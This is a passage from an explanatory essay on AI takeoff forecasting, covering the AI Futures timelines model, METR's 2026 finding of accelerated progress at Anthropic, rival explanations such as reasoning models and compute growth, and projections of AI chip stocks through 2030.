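The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, includes both effects in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In the model, research compute limits how many experiments a company can run. Automating coding makes experiments faster to set up, but this helps less and less as chips become the constraint. Progress then depends on getting more from each experiment, which takes "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them.

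If better taste were the only improvement after full automation, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the last in the median simulation. Doublings would get faster in 38% of simulations, and the fastest takeoffs usually come from this group. In the median case, acceleration also requires growing compute or further automation of coding.

The model also gives a rough estimate of how much slower compute growth would delay AI progress. Its median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was December 2031, about five years later than in the group's previous model. About one year of that difference came from projecting slower growth in a leading company's compute and staff, and about another year came from including research compute as an input. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added the time needed to retrain models with new methods, which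 made very fast takeoffs less likely.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their forecasts abruptly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated from the assessment that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

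The update gives 2027 as every author's current forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher", barring a deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median forecast was previously about 2030.

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match the 1.7× speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
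| Recent improvement in research taste continues | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research that is automated keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported productivity keeps rising | Mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least weight because it comes from keeping only the simulations that matched one observation, to which the model had given a very low probability. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2× in May, the forecast moved later. They have not worked out why the model was wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought their change was in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

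### The acceleration in 2026 as a test

METR was confident that training compute did not cause the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores. If compute were the only driver of progress, research compute would then have to explain all of the acceleration. Under the assumptions of the first table, growth in research compute would have had to jump from 4× to nearly 70× a year, or to about 19× at the low end of METR's interval. Tom's Hardware's estimates suggest that Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew 4.9× in the year to the first half of 2026.

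That is strong evidence against the compute-only model with fixed exponents, but it does not show that AI labor is responsible, because a new training method can also change how much progress a given amount of compute produces.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's recent speedup may have the same cause as an earlier one at OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled once, in late 2025. AI agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's speedup, and Anthropic may simply have scaled up the same kind of reinforcement learning a year later.

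Other data support part of this argument. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's time horizon. The best explanation was a separate trend for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the trend for other models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had already noted in December 2025 that horizons were doubling about every four months. Under Whitfill and colleagues' model, that pace would require compute to grow about 11× a year instead of 4×.

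Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, also seems to owe more to compute or human ideas than to AI labor. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic interviewed the people who worked on the model and concluded that they had made the main advances without significant help from AI. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

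METR saw more evidence than these writers and still attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have to decide how far to trust that judgment. One skeptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

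The next year should make it easier to tell which explanation is right. A late switch to reasoning models would raise Anthropic's rate of progress once and then leave it steady, whereas AI that speeds up its own development should make the rate keep rising. The rate will be difficult to measure because tests built from longer tasks cost more to create. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

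Even continued acceleration would not confirm the fixed-compute models, because Anthropic's compute has been growing about fourfold a year. Those models are about what AI researchers could do with no new chips, and no leading company has been in that position. But progress in 2026 has been faster than forecasters expected. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR already considers an acceleration of up to threefold plausible for Anthropic.

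### Compute after spending levels off

JPMorgan expects AI capital expenditure to stop rising in 2028. The table below shows how that would affect the world's stock of AI chips, assuming that companies keep all their old chips running and that sales grow 2.5× a year in 2026 and 2027, then only as fast as price-performance, at 1.49× a year. The last two columns give growth in effective compute for a developer with a constant share of the stock, one with algorithms improving 3× a year and the other with algorithmic progress slowing as in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

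| Year | Sales (million H100-equivalents) | Stock at year end (million) | Growth in stock | Effective compute, algorithms at 3× | Effective compute, algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7× | 8.0× | 5.7× |
| 2027 | 83 | 136 | 2.6× | 7.7× | 5.4× |
| 2028 | 123 | 258 | 1.9× | 5.7× | 3.2× |
| 2029 | 183 | 442 | 1.7× | 5.1× | 2.6× |
| 2030 | 273 | 715 | 1.6× | 4.9× | 2.4× |

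Between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030, effective compute would grow about 140-fold if algorithmic progress kept its pace and about 20-fold if it slowed. At tenfold annual growth, effective compute would grow 1,000-fold.

The timing of the slowdown is uncertain. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow. Not counting any help from AI, this would delay the rapid takeoff in their scenario. By August, Halstead's expectations for spending on AI hardware were higher than in December 2025, when the group last updated its model's compute inputs.

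If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the stock of chips will still be growing about 2.6× a year, and a plateau in spending would affect only what happens afterwards. If it arrives in 2030, developers will have far more chips to run it on, but the stock will be growing only about 1.6× a year. In the AI Futures model's median case, better research taste cannot sustain acceleration by itself, so slower growth in the stock would make a rapid takeoff less likely.
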